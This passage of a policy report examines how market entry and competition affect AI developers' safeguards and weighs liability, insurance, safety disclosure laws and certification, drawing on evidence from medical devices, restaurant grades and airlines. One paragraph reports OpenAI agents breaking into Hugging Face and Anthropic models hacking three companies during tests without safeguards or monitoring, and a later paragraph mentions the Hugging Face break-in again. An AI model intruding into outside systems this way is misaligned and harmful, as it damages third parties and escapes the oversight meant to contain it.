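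Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Anthropic is much smaller than Google and Meta but scores higher than both, while xAI scores very low despite belonging to SpaceX. Limited funds could matter more for Z.ai, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025.

A company's home country also doesn't fully explain its score, because the three companies with failing scores come from the United States, China and Europe. Country may still affect the ratings. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese rules because companies in China face different expectations about what to publish.

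Open weights make a bigger difference to safeguards. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, releasing the weights permanently ends these options and lets users remove the model's built-in safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have all released open-weight models, and doing so can help a follower win users from an established rival. If they chose openness partly for that reason, it is one way that entering late weakens safeguards. But openness also benefits research and competition, so a release that rules out some safeguards isn't necessarily under-investment.

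The founders' aims may matter more than any of these factors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, while Musk wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later, xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth. Neither company's market position changed enough in that time to explain the change in its ranking.

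All these comparisons rely heavily on publicly available models. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warns that companies often run models internally without the usual safeguards. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests it ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. The two highest-rated developers were therefore much less careful in private than the ratings of their public products suggest.

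### Leaders racing each other

OpenAI reportedly shortened its tests, and all three leaders weakened their promises to pause. A race among leaders explains these changes better than a contest between entrants and incumbents, because we would expect the leaders to have kept their safeguards strong if being an entrant were the main cause of weak ones. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in "heated competition" with each other and with China as they prepare to go public.

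Followers look worse than the leaders on published tests and, in DeepSeek's case, on resistance to misuse. But the race doesn't explain why DeepSeek and xAI have weaker safeguards, because the leaders are under at least as much pressure. Anthropic was an entrant too, and Z.ai did much better than DeepSeek in similar circumstances. Being behind probably makes it more tempting to cut safeguards, but whether a company does so seems to depend on its own priorities.

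The leaders' lapses could still do more damage because their models are more capable. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The best US models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A follower with poor safeguards may help many more people attempt an attack, but for now an attack is far more likely to succeed with a leader's model that has its safeguards off.

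## Liability and compulsory insurance

Because liability has the least effect on entrants with little money, some governments have added insurance requirements or made larger companies pay as well.

### How the threat of a lawsuit changes a safety budget

The threat of a lawsuit makes a firm careful only if the firm expects an injured person to trace the harm to its product, sue, prove the case and collect damages. If any of these steps may fail, the firm expects to pay for less than the full harm.

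The earlier safeguard costs $0.8 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. If victims always sue and win, it saves a rich firm $1 million in expected damages, so the firm buys it. If they can prove only half of the harm, it saves $0.5 million, and even an incumbent with $1 billion won't buy it. This could be a serious problem with AI, because victims may not know that a model was involved or be able to show why it went wrong.

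In product cases under strict liability, victims usually have to show that the product was defective, but not that the firm was careless. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, but it can influence firms with less money because a firm that takes enough care owes no damages. In the example, a firm that skips the safeguard has a 2% chance of paying damages, while a firm that buys it owes nothing. Any firm with more than $40 million at stake therefore buys the safeguard. Under strict liability, the threshold is $80 million.

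A court must know what a careful firm would have done to apply a negligence standard, and that is hard to determine for a new kind of product. Strict liability lets the firm decide how much care to take, and the firm usually knows more than the court. It also makes the firm pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so a firm whose product does more harm than good has a reason not to sell it.

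### Making a poor entrant count the full harm

An entrant with $30 million skips the safeguard under either rule because it couldn't pay a $100 million claim in full. A government could require the entrant to buy insurance or hold more assets before it starts selling, or it could make a larger partner, such as an AI model supplier, pay whatever the entrant can't. The table shows how much the $0.8 million safeguard would save each firm.

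| Rule | Saving for the $30m entrant | Saving for the $1bn incumbent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability alone | $0.3m | $1m |
| Negligence alone | $0.6m | $2m |
| Strict liability, full insurance, premium reflects the safeguard | $1m | $1m |
| Strict liability, full insurance, same premium either way | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability, every firm must hold $100m | $1m | $1m |

An insurer that just covers its expected costs would charge $2 million a year without the safeguard and $1 million with it. The discount is larger than the cost of the safeguard, so both firms buy it. If the insurer charges everyone $1.5 million, neither firm buys it. That is worse than having no insurance, because the incumbent would have bought the safeguard if uninsured.

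The safeguard pays for itself only if the insurer passes on at least 80% of the reduction in risk through a lower premium and the policy is large enough. If the policy covers the first $50 million of damages and the entrant's own $30 million is at risk after that, the safeguard saves exactly what it costs.

A minimum-asset rule has the same effect on care as well-priced insurance, but it is harder on a good start-up because the entrant would have to raise another $70 million and keep it available for victims, while insurance would cost it $1 million a year. Making a partner liable avoids both expenses and gives the partner a reason to insist on safeguards, but it works only if the partner can see what the entrant is doing.

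### Insurance for fuel tanks and oil wells

In the late 1980s, the US government required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Many states set up funds that provided the necessary cover for about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's age or condition. The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money in the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own, and owners there had to buy private insurance priced by risk.

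Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that after Michigan ended its state fund, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% compared with neighbouring states that kept their funds. They estimate that Michigan avoided over 3,000 leaks in eight years because insurers rewarded owners for closing or replacing bad tanks. Almost every owner used a state fund where one existed, so the result does not come from careful owners choosing private insurance.

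In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damages beyond their own assets. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' record did not change. We would expect this if small drillers had relied on bankruptcy to escape large claims. Some of the improvement came from the small drillers with the worst records leaving the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

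Insurers in Texas looked partly at a driller's safety history, which a new firm does not have. A careful entrant may therefore pay as much for insurance as a careless one until it builds a record. Insurers also have much better data on old steel tanks than on new AI products.

Firms can sometimes avoid liability by passing a risky asset to someone who can't pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged at the end of their lives. An AI company might similarly license a risky product to a small firm, unless the law kept both liable.

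### What happened when the FDA relaxed its device rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied US medical devices that the FDA had made easier to sell. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. A company generally needs clinical evidence to sell a Class III device. For a Class II device, it usually has to show that the device is equivalent to one already on sale, and for most Class I devices it only has to register its facility.

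The FDA moved 12 established types of device, including soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. In 1996 and 1998 it also moved many simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each type with similar types that never changed class, choosing them by their record over the previous five years. As a check, Rogers compared them with devices that treat similar ailments, and with devices whose rules the FDA relaxed only after the period studied.

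The table gives the results of the first comparison. The safety figures are changes in the number of reports per device type per year, relative to the types that did not move.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms new to medical devices | 600% more submitting devices | 72% more filing patents |
| Device firms new to that type | About 500% more submitting devices | No clear change in patenting |
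| Reports of hospitalisation | 2.97 more | 1.77 fewer |
| Reports of life-threatening events | No clear change | 0.65 fewer (borderline) |
| Reports of death | 0.89 more (borderline) | 0.43 fewer (borderline) |

The 600% increase is from a low base. A device type went from attracting one new firm about every 14 years to one every two years. The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. Rogers (2023) reported a tenfold increase in new firms after moves to Class II and a 200% increase after moves to Class I.

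Rogers attributes the safety results to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company that met the Class II requirements often had substantial protection from injury claims, because courts held that federal clearance overrode state law. A move to Class I removed that protection and gave companies a new reason to be careful. A move from Class III to Class II left it largely in place.

Two further results support this explanation. Larger publicly traded companies became over 150% more likely to patent a safety-related invention after a move to Class I. Smaller ones responded less, and their serious accidents also fell less, as we would expect if they had fewer assets to lose in court. In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I without much changing their makers' exposure to lawsuits. New firms entered, but Rogers found no significant change in serious accidents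 or recalls, which suggests that competition alone did not make devices safer.

### Whether lawsuits made the devices safer

In 1996, the Supreme Court weakened the protection from lawsuits for Class II devices in general, so companies whose devices stayed in Class II became easier to sue at about the same time as those whose devices moved to Class I in the earlier changes. If both groups faced more lawsuits, the difference in their safety is harder to attribute to lawsuits, especially after the 1998 changes.

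The estimated fall of 1.77 in hospitalisation reports is relative to the comparison devices. The affected types averaged only 0.14 such reports a year before the move to Class I, so reports about the comparison devices must have risen by much more than reports about the affected types. Some of that gap could reflect changes in reporting, as the FDA's accident database also began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996.

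Rogers has reasonable answers to this concern. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group. The decline remained when Rogers adjusted for how often doctors used the devices, although this was possible for only 15 device types. Recalls also eventually fell by about half. Safety itself therefore likely improved, and lawsuits probably contributed, but the study does not show how much.

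Hospitalisation reports rose after devices moved from Class III to Class II, both in Rogers's preferred comparison and under several other statistical methods, although the abstract states that severe adverse events "do not increase." This may be because more patients used the devices, but Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to data on their use.

Rogers's estimates also imply that a move to Class II reduced safety for device types less than about 30 years old and improved it for older ones. For moves to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. Companies and regulators presumably know more about how older types of device tend to fail. Chatbots are much younger, so the study only weakly supports relying on lawsuits instead of advance checks for AI.

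The study also does not measure the safety of entrants separately. Even its "smaller" companies were publicly traded, and most start-ups are not. But the moves to Class I brought in many new firms without any sign of more harm, which is evidence against the idea that entry always makes a market more dangerous.

### Suppliers who stopped selling

Making a larger partner liable can persuade it to leave the market. Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw-joint implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial. The litigation took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, although it had earned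 only a few thousand dollars from the implants.

DuPont and several other large companies stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by 36% after 1990 relative to patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started, so the decline was in other kinds of implants. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers.

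In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants from liability, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure does not subtract the injuries avoided because companies never developed some dangerous implants.

Liability does not usually have such a large effect on innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which higher liability risk was associated with more research spending or patenting on average. Their own later study of leading device firms, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits reduced new product launches by the firms sued and by others selling the same kind of device, but did not slow their patenting. A firm that delays a launch to check its product again may be doing what the law intended.

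A company that supplies an AI model to thousands of small firms resembles DuPont in some ways. If it had to pay for all of their accidents, it might refuse to serve medical start-ups, whose fees would be tiny compared with the possible claims. But a model provider can test its model on medical questions, watch for misuse and correct faults, whereas DuPont relied on its customers to judge whether its material was suitable for an implant. Holding the provider liable for defects in the model therefore makes more sense than holding it liable for everything its customers do with it.

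### Developers and the professionals who use AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer whose system sometimes gives false answers and a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on it. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, and the professional can put effort into checking its answers.

If only the doctor is liable, the doctor has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to spend more on accuracy because customers cannot see what it spends. If only the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor checks less. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable is better only when checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to do without checks, the developer should be liable.

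This result suggests that the best rule could change as AI improves. It does not show whether an entrant would respond differently from an incumbent, because the model has only one developer. A developer that could not pay the damages would have less reason to improve its system than the model implies.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict liability to products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Victims must show a defect, damage and a link between the two, but courts can presume some of this when a case is too technical for the victim to prove.

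The directive covers injuries, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A customer whose agent makes a bad investment would need another legal basis for a claim.

The rules apply to a start-up that sells another company's model under its own name and, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* sets out, to component makers and importers. If the start-up went bankrupt, a victim might therefore recover compensation from the supplier of a defective model. But the directive does not generally require manufacturers to buy insurance, so it will do little to make a poor entrant more careful when the fault lies in the entrant's own work.

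The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model would be exempt, but a company that builds the same model into a paid product would not. The exclusion may be harder to apply to a company that releases its weights for free to attract business.

The directive also leaves a gap for harm caused during testing. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover losses from the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A model still in testing also may not count as a product on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate about who should pay in such cases.

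In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have helped victims bring a wider range of claims. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over whether to revive such rules. In response to the argument about innovation, a Green member pointed out that nobody praises an exploding phone charger as "innovative."

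### US lawsuits and bills

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the start-up Character.AI to proceed. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide had sued over his conversations with its chatbots. The judge also allowed her claims against Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology, on the theory that Google had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish how far a larger partner's liability extends.

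The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google launch. If a court accepted that claim, skipping tests to beat a rival would become more expensive for both incumbents and entrants. Virginia's and Oregon's suits over Grok's images could also make it more expensive for companies to harm people who never used their products.

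Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about them. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted on its own.

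None of these measures gives a poor entrant more money to pay damages. They would mainly affect companies worth suing, including the leading developers and well-funded start-ups such as xAI.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make liability more effective for smaller firms, but some insurers have been seeking to cover less AI risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A small firm with such an exclusion still risks its own assets, but these may be too small to give it enough reason to be careful, and the people it harms lose a source of compensation.

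Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays for certain losses if a customer's AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before the insurers agree to cover it, so this comes closer to the Michigan model. The policy is best suited to frequent, measurable mistakes, such as a customer-service chatbot giving wrong answers.

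Rogers suggests requiring liability insurance for device firms with assets below a certain level, so insurers could demand safeguards such as incident reporting. The same rule could work for a small company selling a medical chatbot, if insurers learned to tell good systems from bad ones. If they couldn't, they would charge every entrant a similar price, and the requirement would keep out careful firms along with careless ones.

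The largest AI risks exceed the insurance now on sale. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a firm would buy the safeguard only if it had at least $8 billion at stake, so $300 million of cover would hardly change its decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, possibly through a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Under a mutual, each developer would share its rivals' losses and so have a reason to check their safeguards. The requirement would have to apply to incumbents as well as entrants.

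## Public disclosure of safety records

Customers who can see how safe products are may pay more for safer ones, which gives firms a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a safeguard adds $2 to the cost of a product and spares its buyer $5 of expected harm. If buyers can't tell which products have it, they pay the same for all of them, and a firm that adds it loses $2 on every sale. If they can tell, the firm can charge $3 more, earn an extra $1 per sale and still leave its customers $2 better off. Firms without the safeguard then have to add it, cut their prices or lose sales.

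A careful entrant could gain the most from public disclosure. In Shapiro's model, a new firm sells its first products at a loss because customers assume they are the worst available. A safety grade that customers trusted would let the entrant charge for quality from the start.

In theory, governments may not need to make disclosure compulsory. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if the safest firm publishes its results, customers will assume the firms that don't publish are less safe. The safest of those firms then publishes too, and so on until only the least safe has not. This works only if publishing costs little and customers can trust the results.

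### What buyers need, and why new firms are hard to judge

To compare firms' safety records, customers need a measure that is defined the same way for every firm and enough recorded events to tell safe firms from lucky ones. They have little reason to pay to avoid harm unless they bear it themselves.

New firms have the fewest recorded accidents. Suppose a typical product causes one serious accident per 100,000 uses, and a careless firm's product causes two. Over 2 million uses, a typical incumbent would have about 20 accidents and a careless one about 40, so customers could easily tell them apart. Over an entrant's first 20,000 uses, the typical product has an 82% chance of causing no accidents and the careless one has a 67% chance. Customers therefore learn little from an entrant's clean record. An accident can also mislead them, because one accident in 20,000 uses gives the entrant a published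 rate five times the typical rate, and 18% of entrants with typical products would have at least one.

Inspections partly avoid this problem because an inspector can check a firm's precautions before anything goes wrong. For example, a restaurant can get a hygiene score even if it has never made anyone ill.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a grade card after each inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others made display optional for several months.

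In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared each restaurant's inspection scores before and after grade cards were introduced. Compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Owners may have made the effort because grades began to affect sales. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Afterwards, compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% for a restaurant with an A and 0.7% for one with a B, and lowered it by about 1% for one with a C.

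Inspectors also became more lenient. Scores bunched at exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small fault when a restaurant was a point short of an A. Jin and Leslie therefore looked for an effect on health by comparing hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles from 1995 to 1999 with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders. They estimated that compulsory grades cut food-related admissions by 20%.

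Many governments cited that result when they adopted restaurant grades, but later research casts doubt on it. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer records show a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994, mostly from contaminated eggs. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the grades. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

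Ho and colleagues then ran the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The model showed a drop of about 24% in places that had changed nothing, compared with 27% for Los Angeles in the same data. It also wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of the grades disappeared.

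In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with northern and central California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider this implausible because the drop would have had to spread across ten counties within three months, before inspectors had visited every restaurant in Los Angeles. The egg industry's new safety measures are a much simpler explanation.

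The grades could still have affected health. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out elsewhere that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so a sound study could miss even a large benefit. New York City introduced grades in 2010, and salmonella infections then fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state, according to Food Safety Magazine. Other changes in the city could also explain the difference.

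Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. These findings are fairly good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade and that firms respond to customers. But the study compared restaurants with their own earlier scores, so it mainly shows how existing restaurants reacted, and a new one might react differently.

### Airline safety data

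Airlines are a harder case because crashes are rare. In 1988, GAO looked for a measure that travellers could use to compare airlines and found none that was ready. Accident rates did not differ significantly among similar airlines. Inspection results were more promising, but the FAA had no standard inspection procedure, so results might not be comparable between airlines.

The ValuJet crash happened before the FAA had released its unflattering comparison of low-cost airlines. After the crash, two senators asked the agency to tell the public more. The FAA began putting accident and incident records online in early 1997, and it also began announcing large fines. According to GAO, the site was soon getting several thousand visits a week, which shows some public interest. But visits don't measure whether any airline became more careful, and the FAA did not plan to evaluate the programme until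 the following year.

The FAA's first version was least useful for judging new airlines. Travellers needed the number of flights to calculate an accident rate, and the FAA initially published it only for large airlines from 1991 to 1995. That left out commuter airlines, which had made most of the new airlines' flights in the early 1990s, and any airline that started in 1996. Even with those figures, accident rates for airlines with few flights would have been unreliable. World Airways flew so little in the early 1980s that two accidents gave it an extremely high rate. Publishing that rate could have scared passengers away from an airline that may only have been unlucky.

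Publicity could also discourage reporting. If one airline has 50 hazardous incidents and reports 45, while another has 100 and reports 30, the safer and more honest airline looks worse. Airlines can often avoid recording a near miss, though they can't hide a fatal crash. Ball and colleagues found that drug firms facing more competition announced fewer of the recalls over which managers had a choice, which gives some reason for concern but is only indirect evidence about publicity. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing crashes and its own inspection results while keeping voluntary reports confidential.

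### What AI developers have to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law of its kind. It covers "frontier" developers, those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whatever their revenue, they must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, as ZwillGen, a law firm, explains. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, as PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, notes.

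New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the Illinois law also requires large developers to have independent audits, which New York and California do not.

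The European Commission released a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing it is one way for a company to show it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Rules | Who has the main safety duties | What the public sees | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
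| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500m | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500m | Safety framework and other disclosures | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce that risk | Voluntary; the AI Act allows fines for breaking the underlying rules from August 2026 |

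None of these documents works like a restaurant grade. Each company writes its own framework and chooses many of its own tests, so a customer can't easily compare two of them. The EU code sends the full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. In California, developers report serious incidents to a state office, which publishes only anonymous totals, according to the California Legislature. Customers therefore can't see which company had the incidents. (Robotaxi crash reports do name the company, but usually leave out the mileage.)

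California's law is better suited to informing governments than customers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), says the law is meant to produce evidence for future policy by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving officials the power to check them. These checks are still limited because developers write most of the disclosures themselves and California does not require audits, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

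The penalties in SB 53 may also encourage vague promises. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, so one that commits to little runs less risk of a fine. KPMG (2026) also warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of the state laws.

### Lighter duties for smaller developers

A revenue threshold spares small firms a cost that hardly changes with company size. If the paperwork cost $2 million a year, it would take 4% of a start-up's $50 million revenue but 0.02% of an incumbent's $10 billion. Requiring every developer to file could keep out careful entrants and protect incumbents from competition. Small firms also usually have fewer users who could be harmed.

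California raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this and the removal of compulsory audits among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York's original bill instead covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A start-up that spent $150 million on training and had $50 million in revenue would have met that test, but it is exempt from the heaviest duties under the final law.

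Theory gives us reason to worry about that kind of start-up, because it may be unable to pay for a large accident and has strong reasons to release its model quickly. Its small number of users is also less reassuring if one of them could use the model to build a weapon. A developer's revenue indicates what it can afford, but is a poor guide to how much damage its model could do.

SB 53's revenue threshold does not exempt every newcomer. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so xAI can't avoid the main duties while it belongs to SpaceX. Z.ai's 2025 revenue, by contrast, was well below the threshold. The law also uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up whose sales jump from $100 million to $1 billion keeps its lighter duties during the year it grows fastest, which is when new airlines had their worst incident rates.

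Thresholds based on computing power have a different weakness. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics' concern that an earlier California bill could miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training. This weakness particularly favours followers. Suppose a capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations when the leader first develops it, and the amount needed halves every year. A follower that reaches it two years later needs only 0.75 × 10²⁶, which is below California's limit. The EU would still cover that follower, even if it had no revenue, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, though the code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies.

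Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports limited coverage but argues that the state should keep updating its definition of "frontier" as new entrants become more capable. California must review its definitions annually, starting by January 2027, but the reviewing agency can only recommend changes to the legislature.

An exemption can also hurt careful entrants. In the Los Angeles cities where restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grade cards, an A raised revenue by 3.3%, compared with 5.7% where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean that inspectors hadn't visited yet, which let restaurants with a B hide it. If the law exempts small AI developers, customers can't tell whether one that publishes nothing is hiding poor results. A short set of standard tests, compulsory for every developer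 above a certain level of capability, would cost an entrant less than a full framework and give a careful one results to show its customers.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Diners and airline passengers have reason to care about safety because they could get food poisoning or die in a crash. An AI model's customers have much less reason to care about the victims of a fraud or a cyberattack, and some would prefer a model with weaker safeguards. A published test showing that a chatbot rarely refuses requests could attract customers.

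The state laws concentrate on harms of this kind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Customers would bear only a small part of such a loss. The definition leaves out most smaller harms to outsiders, such as the sexual images that people made with Grok. Business customers may avoid a risky model if they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Otherwise, disclosure protects outsiders mainly when a regulator, court or insurer uses it to make the developer pay or change its product.

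## Certification and extra supervision of new firms

Lawsuits and bad publicity usually affect a firm only after it has started selling, while certification requires it to show that it meets a standard first. A regulator can approve the firm, as the FAA does with airlines, or the product, as the FDA does with drugs. It can also let a new firm start selling and supervise it more closely than its older rivals for a few years.

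Approving a firm mainly helps with inexperience, because the regulator can check whether its managers have done similar work. If the firm must also show that it has money or insurance, approval makes it less likely to be judgment-proof. Approving a product deals with haste. In the earlier example of two firms rushing to release an AI product, a compulsory test would have spared both a first-period loss, since neither could have won customers by skipping it.

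Both kinds of approval come before a firm has grown. New airlines in the early 1990s had an ordinary rate of incidents in their first year and about twice that rate in their third. A check before the first flight was unlikely to catch problems that came with a bigger fleet, which is a good reason to continue supervision after approval.

### What an airline had to prove before flying

GAO's *Certification of New Airlines* (1996) describes the two approvals a US airline needed. The transport department checked whether the managers had enough experience and whether they or the company had a history of safety violations or consumer fraud. The airline also had to pay its start-up costs, hold a reserve worth three months of normal operating costs and insure each aircraft against liability. The FAA separately reviewed the airline's manuals, inspected its aircraft and maintenance facilities, and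 observed its training and flights.

From January 1990 to July 1995, 180 companies applied and 90 began flying, including ValuJet, which passed both checks. Another 47 withdrew or had their applications dismissed or denied, 33 had passed the department's preliminary check but had not started flying, and 10 were waiting for a decision. Officials told GAO that most of the companies that dropped out could not raise enough money. Some of those companies might have skimped on maintenance, but they never flew, so nobody knows how safe they would have been.

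The application fee was not much of a barrier, since applicants paid less than $1,000, while processing an application could cost the government more than $150,000. But before making a final decision, the department invited objections, including from competing airlines, which gave incumbents a chance to slow down a new rival. Keeping out a good airline would also have been expensive for travellers, because the department estimated that new airlines saved them about $4 billion a year.

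### Closer inspection after the first flight

The FAA had no policy of inspecting new airlines more often in 1990–94, although its local offices could choose to do so. They inspected new large airlines much more often than established ones, but inspected new commuter airlines slightly less often, once every 113 departures compared with once every 108 for established ones.

The extra inspections did not reliably go to the airlines that needed them. Flight Safety Foundation reports that 17 new large airlines accounted for 85% of the incidents and enforcement actions in their group. Some of the 17 were inspected once every two departures and others only once every 66. ValuJet had more incidents than average for its number of flights but only about a third as many inspections as new large airlines as a whole. FAA officials suggested that some new airlines flew mostly to airports far from their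 inspectors' offices.

Some inspectors also lacked the right training. Of 37 inspectors GAO interviewed, 16 said gaps in their training made them less effective. One asked for training on Airbus aircraft when an airline started using them, but received it two years after the airline went out of business. Enforcement against airlines was also usually mild. Among 2,286 enforcement cases from 1993 with a known outcome, about two thirds ended in an administrative step such as a warning, a quarter in no action, and only 4% in the suspension or loss of a certificate.

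After the ValuJet crash, the FAA set up a national team to approve new airlines and began supervising each one more closely for its first five years. It also increased the number of its inspectors from 2,324 in 1994 to 3,028 by June 1997. But a shortage of inspections doesn't fully explain the failure to stop ValuJet, because a special FAA programme had already recorded 130 findings about the airline's operations on 6 May 1996, five days before the crash. Extra supervision therefore also depends on officials acting on inspection results in time.

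There is little evidence on whether the new policy made new airlines safer. The FAA applied it to all of them at once, which left no comparison group, and also hired more inspectors for the whole industry at that time. Low-fare and major airlines had similar fatal accident rates over the next decade, but many low-fare airlines were no longer new. Accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. New airlines had 13 in 1990–94. Preventing a third of them would have left about nine, but a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in six.

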